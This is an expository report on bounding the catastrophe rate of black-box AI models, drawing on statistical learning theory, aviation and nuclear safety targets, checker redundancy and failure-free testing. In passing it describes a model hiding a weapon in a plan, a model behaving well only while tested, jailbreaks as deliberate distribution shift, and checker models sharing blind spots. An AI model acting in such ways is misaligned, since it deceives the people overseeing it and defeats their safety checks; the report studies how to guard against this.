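# Catastrophe rates of black-box learned models: what can be guaranteed, and under which assumptions

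## What a catastrophe rate is and what counts as a structural assumption

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples. Training adjusts the function until its outputs on those examples are good on average, which is enough for most purposes. A translation program that garbles one sentence in ten thousand is still useful. But when a model suggests designs for chemical plants or settings for a power grid, one output of the wrong kind could cause irreversible harm. The catastrophe rate is how often a model produces such outputs, and anyone who wants to use the model for these tasks needs grounds for believing that the rate is extremely low or zero.

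That rate is hard to bound because people mostly learn what a modern model does by trying inputs and looking at the outputs. The model contains billions of numbers, called weights, but nobody can yet reliably predict from them what it will do on an untried input. A black-box model is a learned function that people know only through its outputs on the inputs they have tried. Anything they assume about it beyond that observed behaviour is a structural assumption.

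### The definition

Throughout, this report uses a toy case from *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a paper by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of making AI systems do what people intend. In it, an AI engineering assistant receives a description of a project and suggests an action. Most suggestions are useful and some are poor, but one could conceivably lead to large-scale harm, such as the building of a doomsday device. The center reserves the word "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never occur in the real world. By that standard, destroying all life on Earth is catastrophic, while a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is undesirable but not catastrophic. Where to draw the line depends on the application, and a carmaker might draw it elsewhere.

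Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the general form of the quantity:

Pr[ C(M(x)) = 1 ], with x drawn from D.

Here x is a single input, a project description. D is the input distribution, which gives every possible description a probability. M is the model, so M(x) is the action the assistant suggests for project x. C is the catastrophe detector, a procedure that returns 1 if the action is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The catastrophe rate is the probability that C returns 1 when x is drawn from D. If the assistant chooses its words partly at random, the probability also covers those random choices.

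In the running example, the assistant answers a billion requests a year, and its operators accept at most a 1% chance of any catastrophe in that year. The catastrophe rate can therefore be at most about 1 in 100 billion (10⁻¹¹) per request.

The detector C can make mistakes. By default, the Alignment Research Center pictures it as a weaker AI system that its developers trust, with extra time to study each suggestion and permission to question the stronger system about it. Such a detector can miss catastrophes. If it catches a given type only occasionally, the measured rate is too low but still above zero. If it can never recognise some type, and the stronger system can tell which type that is, the measured rate may be zero while the true rate is not. The detector can also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags one harmless action in a billion, the measured rate is a hundred times higher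 than the running example allows. The talk *Low probability estimation* concedes that a full solution to the estimation problem would not settle how to define the catastrophic event.

The center assumes that the operators would need too many resources to run the detector on every suggestion and block the bad ones. It also points out that blocking an action can itself be catastrophic when there is no safe alternative.

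### Averages, rates and worst cases

Average performance, which developers often quote as evidence of safety, does not determine the catastrophe rate. If the assistant answers 99.99% of a billion requests a year correctly, it still gives 100,000 wrong answers, and the damage depends on which requests it gets wrong. Suppose one request in a million, or about 1,000 a year, concerns the storage of a highly toxic gas. A careful version of the assistant handles all of these safely and makes its 100,000 mistakes on matters like bolt sizes. A dangerous version makes 99,000 mistakes about bolts and gives a catastrophic answer to every request about the gas. Both score 99.99%, but the careful version's catastrophe rate is zero, while the dangerous version's is one in a million, which is 100,000 times too high. A test on 10,000 requests would show about one mistake from either version, and only about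 one such test in a hundred would include a question about the gas.

Poor average performance also doesn't imply a high catastrophe rate. An assistant that declines every request has an accuracy of zero, but its catastrophe rate is zero too if declining does no harm.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) traces this gap between average and rare behaviour to the training objective, which averages over inputs and so gives little weight to a small set of unusual ones. It also notes that large-scale use can make low-probability events certain to happen eventually.

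A high-probability guarantee directly bounds the catastrophe rate, over the requests that users will send, by a number p. The procedure that produces this bound has a probability of at most delta of producing a false one, perhaps because the sample of test requests happened to miss the dangerous ones. If delta is 5%, at most one run in twenty ends with a false bound. Lowering delta makes a false bound less likely but does not make the model safer.

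A worst-case guarantee is a statement that C(M(x)) = 0 for every permitted input x. Its great advantage is that it doesn't depend on the input distribution. If requests consist of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible requests. A catastrophe rate of 10⁻¹¹ under a uniform distribution over them would still leave 10³⁸⁹ catastrophic requests, and an attacker needs to find only one.

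Even without an attacker, a bound on the rate holds only for D. Distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in training or testing and those in deployment, can invalidate it. If the rate is 10⁻¹¹, all of it from one kind of request, and that kind becomes a thousand times more common, the rate rises to 10⁻⁸. The expected number of catastrophes in a year of a billion requests then rises from 0.01 to 10. Wu and Hilton give this as their reason for caring about probabilities that look negligible, and cite "jailbreaks", prompts written to make a language model misbehave, as a deliberate shift.

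### Five kinds of structural assumption

Structural assumptions differ in what they are about. With the engineering assistant as the example:

- On the inputs, one might assume that next year's project descriptions will come from the same distribution as the descriptions in the test.
- On the class of functions, one might assume that the assistant's suggestions turn catastrophic only above a certain working pressure.
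- On the model's internals, one might assume that any plan to cause harm produces a recognisable pattern of activity inside the network.
- On the training process, one might assume that it never favoured a model that behaves well only while someone is testing it.
- On available help, one might assume that a trusted engineer will answer correctly whenever the assistant asks.

An ordinary test already relies on an assumption about inputs. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) examines what happens when that assumption fails, using models whose outputs depend on a hidden internal condition that is rare in testing and common in deployment. Where testing cannot settle the risk, the paper recommends architectural constraints, training guarantees, interpretability methods, and deployment monitoring. Each remedy adds another kind of assumption.

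The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a programme that does not assume a model's unseen behaviour resembles its seen behaviour, because training has optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them. The programme does allow sampling to learn what users ask for, since requests have not been optimised in that way. It therefore still relies on an assumption about the inputs, which might not hold if an attacker wrote requests to cause harm.

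The VC dimension, named after the mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the usual measure of how much an assumption about the class of functions rules out. Each function in the class labels every input 1 (catastrophic) or 0 (safe). The class "shatters" a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling the set, some function in the class produces those labels. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia define the VC dimension as the size of the largest set the class can shatter.

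Thresholds on a line are a simple example. Suppose a suggestion is catastrophic exactly when the working pressure x exceeds some unknown value a. Each value of a gives one function in the class. A single pressure can receive either label, depending on a. Two pressures, such as 3 and 5 bar, cannot receive every combination of labels, because no threshold makes the lower one catastrophic and the higher one safe. The VC dimension is therefore 1. Now suppose a suggestion is catastrophic exactly when the pressure lies between two unknown values a and b. Intervals can produce all four labelings of two points, but no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2. Lecture notes from the University of Delaware work through both classes.

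This difference changes what a test can prove. Under the threshold assumption, one safe result at 5 bar shows that a is at least 5, so every lower pressure is also safe. A single observation therefore gives a worst-case guarantee over a whole range. Under the interval assumption, safe results at 3 and 5 bar do not rule out a catastrophic band around 4. More generally, if a class shatters d inputs, safe behaviour on d − 1 of them does not determine whether the last one is safe, because the class contains two functions that fit all the observations, one safe on the last input and the other catastrophic.

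Neural networks are a very flexible class of functions. For networks whose units compute piecewise linear functions, *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) gives an upper bound on the VC dimension proportional to W × L × log W, where W is the number of weights and L the number of layers, and a lower bound of nearly the same size. With a billion weights and a hundred layers, the product is about two trillion, ignoring constant factors, so assuming only that the assistant is some network of that size is a very weak assumption.

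The dimension is still finite, which matters in theory because a class is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Ben-David (2015) recalls this result, the fundamental theorem of statistical machine learning, in *Notes on Classes with Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension 1*. A class is learnable if, with enough examples, a learner can push its error rate below any chosen level with high probability. Knowing that the dimension is finite does not by itself tell us how many examples are needed to reach a level of 10⁻¹¹.

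### Where the question came from

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues asked for guarantees that after some initial period "the system makes zero significant mistakes". They acknowledged that this may seem extreme by the usual standards of machine learning, but considered 95% accuracy insufficient because even a single error could be highly undesirable.

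Taylor and colleagues also objected to the assumptions behind the existing guarantees. Most of the results they surveyed required either a very simple class of functions or test inputs drawn independently from a distribution the learner could already sample in training. They thought both assumptions were far too strong for a rich environment, partly because deployment itself changes the inputs. In their example, the Soviets may start to disguise their tanks once they learn of a classifier that distinguishes American tanks from Soviet ones. Spammers already rewrite their messages in response to spam filters.

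In a February 2018 essay, Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, called the difficulty of getting good worst-case performance one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI systems built with ordinary machine learning might prove impossible. He still saw reason for hope, provided that researchers aimed for a narrower goal.

Christiano distinguished benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, the model meets an unfamiliar situation and behaves incompetently, with no systematic tendency against human values, as when an assistant misjudges an unusual soil and proposes a weak foundation. In a malign failure, the model remains competent but applies its intelligence to a wrong goal, for example by hiding a weapon in a factory plan. Nobody can remove every benign failure, because training cannot cover every situation.

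Malign failures looked more tractable to him because deliberate harm takes skill, and a model acquires skill only in the parts that training exercises. Any machinery that produces a malign failure must therefore already run on the training data, where its output happens to be harmless. Someone who understood how the model works on that data might find the machinery without first guessing the input that triggers it. He added that this is much more plausible when the overseer is considerably smarter than the model. The argument depends on assumptions about training, the model's internals and the available help, so it doesn't apply to someone who can observe only outputs.

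The distinction sorts failures by their cause, so excluding malign ones brings the catastrophe rate to zero only if incompetence never leads to catastrophe. The Alignment Research Center has since argued that catastrophic actions are too complex for a system to take by chance. This is convincing for doomsday devices but much less so for a chemical plant, where one badly placed valve might cause a catastrophe. Christiano admitted that the distinction is not always sharp. In his example, a system that searches for the plan scoring highest on a slightly wrong model of human preferences starts from an innocent error and ends up working against people.

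Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the proposed techniques could deliver guarantees, both in comments on the essay and in *Alignment Newsletter #43* (Shah, 2019). He allowed that training against the failures found by a search might remove every failure, but he saw no way to know that it had. Formal verification, which tries to prove that no input leads to a bad output, needs a precise specification of "bad" that nobody can write down. Using a slow, trusted overseer as the specification seemed to him to require a great deal of resources. He thought that inspecting the model's workings would add safety without guaranteeing it, and he read Christiano as assuming that models do not generalise well beyond their training data.

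Christiano denied making that assumption. He claimed only that the intelligent parts of a model must do something on the training data, and Shah accepted the clarification. Christiano also argued that if a specification is somewhat slower than the model, verification should require only somewhat more computation. Shah replied that a worst-case guarantee would probably take orders of magnitude more queries than training does. Christiano responded that this need not hold if the property is easy to satisfy and the task is hard to learn, so that most of the model's capacity goes into the task. The disagreement came down to whether "never act catastrophically" is easy to satisfy. Christiano did not refute Shah's point about knowing that a search is complete, and his essay had already conceded that a search can always miss something.

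Shah's newsletter also gives a short argument that some assumption is unavoidable. Suppose the world could behave in any way that a computer program can, and the detector's label depends only on outcomes. Then for any outcome labelled catastrophic, some possible world produces it whatever the agent does, so no agent is safe in every possible world. A guarantee therefore requires either an assumption that limits what the world can do or a detector that also evaluates the agent's actions, for example by whether their bad results were predictable from the information the agent had.

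## Setting the rate the model must meet

The operators of the engineering assistant will accept at most a 1% chance of any catastrophe in a year. Before they can test or train the assistant against that limit, they need to convert it into a limit on the risk from a single request.

### From a yearly tolerance to a rate per request

Let p be the catastrophe rate and N the number of requests in a year. The assistant gets through one request safely with probability 1 − p. If the requests are independent draws from the same distribution, it gets through all of them safely with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one catastrophe is therefore

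1 − (1 − p)^N.

Expanding (1 − p)^N gives 1 − Np, plus a term of about (Np)²/2 and smaller terms. When Np is small, the probability of a catastrophe, 1 − (1 − p)^N, is therefore almost exactly Np. A 1% tolerance means Np = 0.01, and with N = 10⁹ that gives p = 10⁻¹¹, or 1 in 100 billion. The full formula gives 1.005 × 10⁻¹¹, which is half a percent higher.

Np is an upper limit on the chance of a catastrophe even when the requests are not independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate probabilities. The limit therefore holds even if dangerous requests arrive in bursts, for example because one customer submits the same project fifty times. But Np is a poor estimate of that chance once it is no longer small. The formula gives 63% at Np = 1 and 99.995% at Np = 10.

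Suppose the assistant instead served one specialist firm, which used it a thousand times a year. The same 1% tolerance would then allow a rate of 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000. This target is a million times looser, although the model and the possible harm are the same.

The tolerance also has to apply to a stated set of services over a stated period. One service with a 1% risk of catastrophe each year has a 9.6% risk over ten years. If a hundred companies each ran such a service, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year would be 63%. Keeping their combined risk to 1% a year would limit each company to about 0.01% a year, or 10⁻¹³ per request.

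Engineers often state targets per hour of service. A billion requests a year is about 114,000 an hour, so a rate of 10⁻¹¹ per request is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

### What established industries require

The central figure in civil aviation is one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives this as the approximate upper limit on the average probability of each catastrophic failure condition, defined as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The figure goes back to British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems, which gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Because checking that total hazard by hazard was impractical, they assumed that an aircraft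 has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹.

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, also derives the number from the size of a fleet. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten catastrophic failure conditions each, a budget of 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition means that no particular condition is expected to occur in the fleet's lifetime. A single condition at the limit has Np = 0.01, which gives a 1% chance of occurring by the formula above. The hundred conditions together have Np = 1, so a fleet with every condition at the limit would have a 63% chance of at least one catastrophic failure.

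Rushby notes that recent aircraft types number in the thousands and fly much more than earlier ones, yet regulators have kept 10⁻⁹. In a fleet of 5,000 aircraft with the same hours each, a single condition at the limit would have a 39% chance of occurring. The FAA defends the old value by citing a service record it considers acceptable, and adds that the figures are not accident-rate goals. That defence depends on decades of flights in which aircraft did better than the limit. The assistant's operators have no such record, so if demand rises fiftyfold, they have to cut p by a factor of 50.

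The FAA also requires, with narrow exceptions, that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. If experience indicates that a failure condition can occur, a calculated rate of 10⁻⁹ does not by itself show compliance.

The figure is harder to use for software. The 1988 edition of the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* stated that its methods did not directly apply to software, because nobody could feasibly assess the number or kinds of errors left after development and testing. The 2024 edition accepts "development assurance" for complex systems that nobody can test exhaustively. This is planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation, and it must be more rigorous when a failure would do more harm.

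Under the DO-178B guidelines, developers had to meet 66 objectives, such as reviews and tests, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and 65 for the next level down, where the tolerable failure rate is a hundred times higher. Rushby calls this a conundrum, since the objectives all concern correctness and it isn't obvious how more evidence of correctness establishes a lower failure rate. One answer, which he credits to Bertolini, Strigini and Littlewood, is that the extra work makes the software more likely to be perfect, meaning that it will never fail dangerously.

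The approach has a good record. When Rushby wrote, investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error. He partly credited conditions outside the guidelines, including thorough accident investigation and an industry that changes slowly. In the later Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software acted on a faulty reading from one sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. That fits Rushby's observation that most software errors come from incorrect requirements, which the code then carries out. A learned model is poorly suited to this kind of assurance because developers cannot trace a requirement such as "never propose a weapon" to particular weights as they can trace one to lines of code.

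IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic safety systems, covers a much wider range of equipment. The IEC's overview of the standard (2022) starts from the risk that society accepts in a given context and works back to the performance a safety function needs. The standard has four safety integrity levels, each ten times stricter than the one below. The levels limit the probability of failure per demand for equipment that acts only when something else goes wrong, and the number of dangerous failures per hour for equipment in continuous use. According to Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*, level 4, the strictest, means between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ per demand, or between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per hour, while level 1 means between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ per hour. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE, treats 10⁻⁹ per hour as the lowest rate anyone can claim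 for a high-integrity system in continuous use.

The running example's rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour of service falls in the range of level 1, which makes it surprisingly lenient by this measure. The rate per request looks extreme only because the assistant answers so many requests.

The levels nominally cover software, but their numerical targets don't apply to it. According to an extract from the commission's guidance in Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity*, engineers can generally demonstrate the target rates only for random hardware failures, such as a worn-out component. They have to judge software qualitatively because its failures are systematic, meaning they come from mistakes in the specification or the code.

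Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, argues that this distinction misleads people into thinking that systematic failures need no probabilities. A program that fails on some input will fail on it every time, but nobody knows when a user will next supply that input, so the time of failure is uncertain. The same reasoning applies to a learned model with fixed weights.

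Littlewood also gives examples of the reliability required of software in safety analyses. The protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, could fail at most once in 1,000 demands. Aircraft flight control may need a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and he had heard of 10⁻¹² per hour for some railway applications. Sizewell's figure is so much looser partly because a reactor rarely needs its protection system. If a demand came once in ten years, a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand would mean 10⁻⁴ expected failures a year, before counting any backup.

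The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets its safety goals for the whole plant. Its *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes how it chose them. In 1986, the NRC set its main objectives relative to the risks people already face. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for people living nearby, and the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to the local risk of death from cancer. The NRC also proposed a guideline that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. In 1990, it endorsed a benchmark of less than once in 10,000 reactor-years for damage to the reactor core, which is an earlier stage of an accident.

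A hundred reactors at the core-damage benchmark would have about a 1% chance per year of at least one core-damage accident, the same as the assistant's tolerance. But the containment building can still protect the public after core damage, whereas the assistant's 1% is the chance of the catastrophe itself. If the assistant's operators adopted the large-release figure as their yearly tolerance, the target would fall to 10⁻¹⁵ per request, or about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is below the lowest rate the HSE would let anyone claim for a single system.

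The NRC did not make these figures licensing requirements, because it thought the uncertainties in the underlying risk assessments were too large. It also had trouble defining a "large release", the event to which its one-in-a-million figure applied. Its staff tried several definitions and concluded that, under any of them, the figure would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives behind it. The commission ended the effort in 1993. An AI developer has the same problem defining a catastrophe.

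### Words and numbers for frontier AI

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. Each company could define its thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors, and did not have to give a probability. Companies have relied mainly on capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. They tend to state their conclusions about risk in words rather than numbers. In a pilot report of October 2025, Anthropic described the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low, but not completely negligible".

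Words can specify the required rate if everyone knows which numbers they stand for. The FAA uses "remote" for a failure condition with a probability between about 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, and "extremely improbable" for about 10⁻⁹ or less. Without such definitions, "very low" could mean 10⁻¹¹ per request, which meets the assistant's target, or 10⁻⁹, which means one expected catastrophe a year.

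Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, examined the case for numerical risk thresholds. Such a threshold might state that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider this more principled than a capability threshold because it addresses the harm directly. Their main objection is that nobody can yet estimate such risks reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. In their view, regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

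Their objection is a serious one. British regulators could start from aircraft accident records, and the NRC could start from mortality statistics and work down to reactor parts whose failure rates engineers had studied. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, and new models have such different capabilities that even last year's experience may not apply to them.

The NRC's advisory committee faced a milder version of the problem in 1987. It acknowledged that reactor risk estimates relied on variable data, poorly understood physics and inevitably incomplete analyses, but concluded that numerical goals would still help regulators and industry make more balanced and consistent decisions. For the assistant, a target of 10⁻¹¹ is useful even before anyone can verify it, because it makes it easier to see when the evidence is too weak. A test with no failures in 10,000 requests might justify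 calling the rate "very low", but is far too small to show that the assistant meets the target.

### How a safeguard relaxes the target

The target of 10⁻¹¹ applies to suggestions that reach the world. If a checker examines every suggestion first, the assistant's own catastrophe rate can be higher. If a suggestion is catastrophic with probability p, and the checker passes a catastrophic suggestion with probability m, then catastrophes get through at a rate of p × m. If the checker misses 1 in 10,000 catastrophic suggestions, independently of what made the assistant fail, the assistant's own rate can be as high as 10⁻⁷. The assistant would then make about a hundred catastrophic suggestions a year, and the checker would stop all of them in 99 years out of 100.

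The value of m has to be measured on the assistant's own catastrophic suggestions. If a team tests the checker on errors the team has planted, it learns the miss rate only for planted errors. If the assistant's real errors are harder to spot, the factor of 10,000 is too large.

Now suppose that the assistant and the checker share some blind spots, so that in 10% of cases whatever leads the assistant to make a catastrophic suggestion also leads the checker to pass it. In the other 90% the checker still misses 1 in 10,000. The overall miss rate is

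m = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.1001,

and the gain falls from 10,000 to about 10. The assistant's target becomes 10⁻¹⁰. Improving the checker hardly helps, since a checker that never missed any of the other 90% would still give a gain of only 10. Nor would a second or third checker with the same blind spots. An operator who can afford to check only a random 90% of suggestions meets the same ceiling.

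Engineers who duplicate hardware already allow for this. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2012) uses values of 2%, 10% and 20% for the share of undetected failures that have a common cause. The table applies these shares, and a much smaller one, to the assistant and its checker.

| Share of catastrophic suggestions the checker misses for a common cause | Overall miss rate | Gain | Assistant's target per request |
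|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.01% | 0.0002 | 5,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2% | 0.0201 | 50 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10% | 0.1001 | 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20% | 0.2001 | 5 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

To keep even half of the gain, the operators would have to show that the shared failures make up no more than 1 in 10,000. The common-cause method in IEC 61508-6 (IEC, 2010) covers hardware-related failures, so it gives them no ready-made value for a pair of AI models.

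The error rate of human reviewers is also hard to estimate. The FAA considers it infeasible at present to quantify the probability of flight crew errors. Instead, it asks manufacturers to check that a warning will appear, that the crew will recognise it and that they can reasonably be expected to respond in time. An operator who claimed that human engineers miss only 1 in 10,000 dangerous suggestions would be giving the kind of figure that the FAA thinks can't currently be calculated for flight crews.

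### Why separate systems fail together

Two systems can fail together even if their makers never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two programs each fail on 1 in 1,000 inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1 input in a million. But suppose all the failures occur on the hardest 1% of inputs, where each program fails 10% of the time, independently of the other. Each program still fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs overall, but both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times as many.

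John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification for deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million randomly generated inputs. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

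Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, regard this as a comprehensive rejection of independence. They point out that the experiment also showed considerable benefits, on average, from running three programs and taking the answer of any two that agreed. Diversity is therefore worth having, and some aircraft and railway systems that use it have proved very reliable. But it is hard to state how reliable a particular pair is. Burns and Littlewood consider working out how strongly two versions depend on each other essentially as hard as assessing the whole system as a black box.

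Language models seem to share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Errors were more correlated between models from the same company or with the same architecture, but larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

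These measurements make it hard to assume that a checker would miss as few as 1 in 10,000 of the assistant's catastrophic suggestions, although they come from ordinary test questions and so don't measure that share directly. The FAA requires the manufacturer to show that failures are independent, and otherwise counts them as a single failure. Under that rule, a checker built on a similar language model would not count as a separate safeguard until its makers had shown that it fails for different reasons than the assistant does.

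Burns and Littlewood develop an earlier solution to this problem by Littlewood and Rushby, which pairs a complex system with a second one simple enough that it might be perfect. The assistant's second system could be a fixed program that rejects any design outside certain limits on pressure, temperature and materials. Let q be the probability that this program has a flaw. A catastrophe happens only if the assistant produces a catastrophic design and the program is flawed. Whether the program has a flaw does not depend on which request comes next, so the two events are independent, and the catastrophe rate is at most p × q. The operators no longer need to know how the two systems' failures overlap.

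If they are 99% sure that the program is perfect, the assistant's target rises from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁹. All the remaining risk then comes from the 1% chance that the program is flawed. Even if the flaw lets every catastrophe through, the chance of at least one in a year is 63% in that case, or about 0.6% overall.

The estimates of the two numbers may still be linked, because an expert who has misunderstood what makes a chemical plant dangerous could be too optimistic about both the assistant and the program. Burns and Littlewood argue that this link is absent for software that must meet deadlines, where one estimate rests on measurement and the other on formal analysis. A deadline is also easy to state, but a perfect filter for a general engineering assistant would need limits that exclude every catastrophic design, and nobody knows how to write them all down.

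## What failure-free testing can show

The most direct evidence that the engineering assistant is safe would be a long run of test requests without a catastrophe. The operators sample the requests, run the detector on each of the assistant's suggestions, and prevent the suggestions from being used outside the test. A run without catastrophes puts an upper bound on the catastrophe rate, regardless of how the model works or was trained. Every other guarantee requires an assumption about the model itself.

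### The rule of three

The chance of a clean run follows the same formula as the chance of a clean year: for n independent tests at a catastrophe rate of p, it is (1 − p)^n. This is never more than e^(−np), so a model with a rate of p or higher has at most that chance of a clean run. To keep the chance at or below delta, the operators need

n ≥ ln(1/delta) / p.

At 95% confidence, delta is 0.05 and ln(1/delta) is about 3, so about 3/p failure-free tests rule out a failure rate above p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 99% confidence, the factor is 4.6. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) tabulate both factors in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* for engineers who assess software under IEC 61508.

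| Rate to rule out, per request | Clean tests at 95% | Clean tests at 99% | Time for the assistant's users to send the 95% number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,600 | 1.6 minutes |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 16 minutes |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 2.6 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 1.1 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 11 days |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million | 110 days |
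| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 3 years |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 30 billion | 46 billion | 30 years |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 300 billion | 460 billion | 300 years |

The 95% describes the test procedure, so passing the test does not mean that a model has a 95% chance of having a catastrophe rate of p or less. For example, if every model a company builds has a rate above p, so does every model that passes.

Analyzing the same results differently can't reduce the required number of tests, n. Any procedure that approves perfect models must approve every model that passes all n tests, because a perfect model always passes them. It will therefore approve a model with failure rate p with probability at least (1 − p)^n, which is about 37% when n = 1/p.

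Judging the answers may be a bigger obstacle to 300 billion tests than computing power. If each answer takes ten seconds on one machine, the tests take 95,000 machine-years, which 100,000 machines could finish in a year. At ten minutes per answer, human engineers would need 50 billion hours to judge them, or a year's work from 25 million people. Realistic requests would also run out, since users send only a billion a year. The operators could generate more with another model, but then the bound would apply to the generator's distribution, which may lack the odd requests that matter.

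If the run contains one catastrophe, the 95% limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. In practice, developers would then repair the model, and the repaired model would have no test record.

### What the test still assumes

Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their guidance because developers were putting operating hours into the formula without checking whether it applied. In their example, a client wants to use an operating system in a critical product and has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure of the relevant function. These hours are weaker evidence than they appear, because the system keeps information in memory from one moment to the next. A single "input" is therefore everything that reaches the system between start-up and shut-down, and such a sequence almost never recurs. The same problem would arise if the assistant remembered earlier conversations, and a test request would then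 have to include a realistic history.

The formula requires independent tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model with two unknowns, the probability that a test fails and the probability that the next test also fails after a failure. Suppose the second probability is nine in ten. Failures then come in bursts of ten on average, and a run without failures is much more likely than it would be with independent tests at the same overall failure rate. The operators would therefore need about 30/p tests instead of 3/p.

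The test inputs must also come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions be identical, and give the example of critical software that stops doing its normal job and enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. A log of ordinary use will rarely contain that combination. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends it, the software will keep failing, even though the old and new inputs differ in only one respect.

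If no request is more than k times as likely in use as in the test, the catastrophe rate in use is at most k times the rate in the test. When k is 10, the same bound on the rate in use therefore requires ten times as many tests. If a kind of request never appears in the test distribution, no such k exists, and a failure-free test provides no evidence about that kind of request. The program's surroundings matter too. Ladkin and Littlewood describe developers who assured assessors that their program did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

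If the detector catches only half of all catastrophes, the required number of tests doubles. Even one false alarm per billion harmless answers would mean about 300 false alarms in the 300 billion tests, and someone would have to judge each one correctly.

Finally, the model has to stay the same, and the operators have to count every model they tried. Suppose a developer tests twenty versions, each with a rate of exactly p, on 3/p requests each. On average one version passes without a failure, and the chance that at least one does is 64%. A report on that version alone would appear to give 95% confidence that its rate is below p. A model that behaves differently when someone is testing it is a more serious violation of the assumption.

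### Test durations for critical software

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long such tests would take for aircraft. A system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure during a ten-hour flight would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing ten copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 copies would cut it to 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought that budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

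Civil aviation applies a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour to each catastrophic failure condition. At that rate, one copy of a model running continuously would take 114,000 years on average to fail once. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher would take three times as long without any failure, or 342,000 years.

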